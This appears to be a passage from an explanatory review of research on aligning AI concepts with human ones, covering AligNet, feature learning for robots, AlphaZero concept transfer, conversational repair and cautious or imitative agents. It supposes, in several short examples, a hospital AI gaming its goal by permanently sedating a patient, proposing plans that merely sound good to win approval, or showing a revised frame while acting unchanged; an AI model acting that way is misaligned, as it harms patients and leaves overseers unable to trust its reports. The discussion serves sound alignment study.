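Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, trained models on human similarity directly. Their method, AligNet, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It starts from an odd-one-out task in which people see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two. If a vision model represents a picture by a list of numbers x, AligNet first fits a single adjustment

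x′ = Wx + b

so that the similarities between adjusted lists predict people's choices and how unsure people are. The adjusted model, called the teacher, then makes odd-one-out choices for a much larger collection of photographs. Other vision models train to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, so a small amount of human data goes a long way.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the result on new choices from 473 people. When the pictures came from very different categories, the original models matched the majority's choice 36–57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After training, they matched it 66–69% of the time. Individual people matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, and the models could do better because they had learned to predict the majority. For finer distinctions within a category, the trained models scored 59–63%, slightly below the 66% agreement among people.

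One model had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they shared a similar texture, colour or background. After training, it represented lizards as similar to other animals. The trained models were also up to 9.5 percentage points more accurate on photographs that classifiers usually get wrong.

AligNet mainly helps when an AI's concept differs from ours, as with the lizards. It might also bring together a concept that a model stores in pieces, since W can strengthen a combination of variables. But W can only recombine information the model already has, so the teacher cannot gain a concept that requires information it lacks.

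People's similarity judgements also change with context. Suppose the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. People who are also shown a picture of a deer pick the canoe. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) uses the context picture to determine how much each aspect of the other pictures counts. This improved accuracy by up to 15%, and it also helped models already trained with AligNet.

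An AI that knows more than its teachers may draw distinctions that they cannot. If a hospital AI can tell apart two diseases that doctors see as one, training it to agree with the doctors would make it worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is flawed and varies between people and cultures, and that matching it perfectly may not be desirable.

### Teaching the AI a feature it lacks

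A robot carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and its owner pushes the arm away. If the robot's reward depends only on the cup's angle and the arm's distance from the table, the push makes no sense to it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, designed a robot that detects this and asks for help. It assumes that a person who wants reward R will choose the path τ with probability

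P(τ) ∝ exp(β · R(τ))

and estimates β from the push. A low β means that the robot's features do not explain what the person did.

The robot then asks for *feature traces*. The owner places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. A small network learns a feature φ that falls along each trace, using

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

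Each pair of positions on a trace gives one comparison, so a trace with 39 positions gives 741 comparisons. The robot adds φ to its list of features, then uses the original push to work out how much the new feature matters.

Twelve people each taught three features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to those taught by experts than to untrained features. Rewards built from the participants' features were also more accurate than rewards that a standard method learned from experts' demonstrations on a real robot arm. However, the participants all had a technical background, and Bobu and colleagues told them which features to teach. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. A person teaches the robot each feature separately before teaching it the task.

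This is the most direct response to a missing concept, but the robot may learn a proxy instead. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found that none of their models could learn from such movements that only the laptop mattered. When they kept the robot's path fixed and moved the laptop instead, one of the four models learned the right feature, and two learned to avoid too wide an area. Ngui and colleagues produced all the examples themselves and have not yet tested the method on other people.

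Wellness would be much harder to teach. Bobu and colleagues suspect that people would not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature like comfort. A nurse could show a hospital AI recordings of frightened patients calming down, but the AI might learn to look for stillness, which sedation also produces. She can't change a patient's fear while keeping everything else the same, as Ngui and colleagues did with the laptop.

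The method also depends on someone noticing a problem. If an AI does harm that its teachers don't recognise, nobody corrects it, and it gets no signal that a feature is missing.

### Teaching people the AI's concepts

We could learn an AI's concepts and state our goals in those terms, instead of giving it our concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn the concepts of AlphaZero, a system that became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself.

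They looked for concepts that explain AlphaZero's plans. When AlphaZero considers a position, it compares many possible continuations. Let z⁺ be its activations along the continuation it prefers and z⁻ its activations along a worse one. A concept is then a direction v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

and uses as few of the network's units as possible. Some concepts work the other way round, because AlphaZero prefers plans that avoid them.

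Schut and colleagues tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept behind each of these directions from examples, and discarded the 97.6% that it could not learn. They also discarded concepts that they could describe as well with positions from human games as with positions from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

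| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each solved only 12 to 16 puzzles per round, so the fourth grandmaster's gain was one extra puzzle. Together they went from about 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the gain may reflect a better general sense of how AlphaZero plays. One concept, which involved playing for space with fewer pieces, seems not to have been taught successfully, because a grandmaster found the right move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

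The grandmasters learned from examples because the concepts have no names. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues describe one concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they think any such label oversimplifies it.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A good word would be precise enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. The paper demonstrates one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Both words express ideas that people already have, so the demonstrations don't test whether a new word can convey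 a machine's concept to people.

This approach helps when the AI has a different concept from ours, and it is the only one here designed for an AI that has more knowledge than its teachers. But Schut and colleagues chose concepts because they were easy to teach, and taught them to some of the best players in the world. Learning a hospital AI's concepts also wouldn't make them the right ones. Doctors might learn exactly what the AI's concept of "stable" is and still be unable to express "well" in its terms.

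### Settling differences in conversation

People often deal with mismatched concepts by talking. For example, someone might ask a designer to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old" and get bright colours and cartoons when she wanted less text and bolder shapes. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, September 2026) sets out how people and AIs could repair such differences. It represents each side's interpretation as a *frame*, which lists the attributes that matter, their preferred values, how the attributes depend on each other, any constraints, and the priorities among them.

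The AI would show the person its frame, and she could change it in three ways. She could add information ("children will see this from across a hallway"), suggest another way of thinking ("more like a museum than a birthday party"), or edit the frame itself ("readability matters more than novelty"). The AI would then try again, and they would repeat this until any remaining differences no longer mattered for the task.

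A daughter could use this method to discover that a hospital AI takes "comfortable" to mean free of pain and sleeping well. She could then add that her father should not be afraid, which would correct a concept that differs from hers. The method could also help when a concept is scattered, because she could name the pieces the AI should combine.

Nobody has shown how well this works. Subramonyam and colleagues apply their framework to problems that users had with three earlier systems, but they do not test the repairs they suggest. They also point out that the displayed frame may not match what happens inside the model. The AI might add "not afraid" to its list and go on choosing treatments as before, like the language models that rated words well but listed their properties differently.

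Even an honest conversation covers only a few cases. Rane and colleagues cite Quine's example of a linguist who hears the word "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. It could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a stage in a rabbit's life, and nothing the speaker does will settle which. People usually understand each other anyway because they have similar bodies and experiences, so they tend to guess the same meaning. An AI may guess differently in cases the conversation doesn't cover, and a person is unlikely to ask about a case she doesn't understand.

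### Acting cautiously when meanings disagree

An AI could also keep several possible meanings of its goal and be careful where they disagree. This is aimed at concepts that pass every test and then fail under a wider search. Take the earlier choice between treating a patient's infection and sedating him permanently. Suppose the AI is 95% confident that "well" means stable, calm and free of pain, and gives a 5% chance to a meaning that also requires being awake and active (the scores are invented):

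| Plan | First meaning | Second meaning | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the infection | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.805 | 0.80 |
| Sedate permanently | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.943 | 0.05 |

An AI that maximises the weighted average will sedate him, as it would whenever its confidence in the first meaning exceeded about 82%. An AI that compares the plans by their worst scores will treat him.

This protects the patient only if the right meaning is on the list. A longer list is more likely to include it, but it also lets silly meanings rule out plans. If every plan scores 0 under one of those meanings, the worst-case rule can't choose between the plans.

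Asking people is less wasteful, because if each answer rules out half of the remaining meanings, ten yes/no questions are enough to choose among 1,000. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that works out what to ask about. Suppose a person demonstrates how to carry a cup past a laptop, always keeping the cup upright but passing the laptop at very different distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot tells her that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation, this recovered people's rewards better than asking about random features. In a study with a real robot arm, people also gave more informative demonstrations when they knew what the robot was unsure about.

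Merker and colleagues assume that "distance to the laptop" is already on the robot's list of features. Armstrong's splintering test addresses the harder case of extending a concept to new situations, where new facts create meanings that nobody had distinguished. The test is meant to tell an AI when to stop and ask, but people may not have an answer. For example, nobody who defined "healthy" had decided whether it covered a mirror-image dog.

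If an AI knows much more than its teachers, it may have to ask them about plans they cannot understand. It can still decline to act on those plans, but it then gives up whatever good they would have done.

### Imitating people or seeking their approval

If an AI predicts what a good nurse would do and then does that, it doesn't need a goal that refers to wellness. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth calls pure imitation of humans the one major exception to the problem, but adds that it has other, mostly unrelated problems. These come largely from the shortcomings of people, especially groups of people.

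An AI that imitated humans perfectly would avoid all four kinds of failure, because it would not search for whatever scored highest on some concept. Nurses do not keep patients permanently sedated to stop them complaining, so an AI that copied nurses would not do so either. With this approach, engineers would want the human simulator that ARC's training strategies try to avoid.

The AI loses any ability to do better than the people it imitates. It might work faster and never get tired, but it would repeat the nurses' mistakes and ignore treatments that no nurse would think of. It also can't copy anyone in a situation that no one has faced, so it has to judge which familiar situations are most similar, and that judgement depends on its own concepts.

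An AI that seeks approval proposes actions, and a person approves those she expects to turn out well. This approach loses less because the AI can suggest a treatment nobody would have thought of, as long as people can recognise that it is good. It also avoids some deception, since the daughter would not approve a plan to coach her father to smile.

But approval has the same weakness as ranking an AI's actions, because people can't reliably judge plans that don't fit their own world model. An AI that proposes whatever people are likely to approve may find plans that merely sound good. To avoid this, people would have to refuse every plan they couldn't follow, which would again give up much of what a more knowledgeable AI could offer.

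### When the AI knows much more than its teachers

Nearly all these methods need people to provide ratings, corrections, answers or approval, and people can't do that reliably for things they don't understand. Those who expect AIs to share our concepts, as Wentworth does for most of the things people care about, can reply that the teachers only need to pick out a concept the AI already has, and that the AI can use its greater knowledge to apply that concept to new cases. GPT-4 did something like this when it learned from GPT-2's labels and outperformed GPT-2.

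For this to work, an AI has to keep human concepts as it surpasses us. AlphaZero provides some evidence that this can happen. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's representations and human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

AlphaZero and human players have the same board, rules and aim, but Schut and colleagues describe a part of human chess that AlphaZero has less reason to learn. A person who is winning may simplify the position to avoid mistakes, and a person heading for a draw may complicate it, hoping the opponent will make one. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and assumes that its opponent will play as well as possible, so it had little use for a concept of what people find difficult. Wellness also depends on human limits, such as what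 frightens or exhausts people.

A language model is much more likely to learn about those limits, because people often write about them. The defenders' answer is therefore more plausible for language models than the evidence from AlphaZero alone would suggest. It is less convincing for plans that nobody has written about, and an AI that knows much more than we do is likely to consider many such plans.
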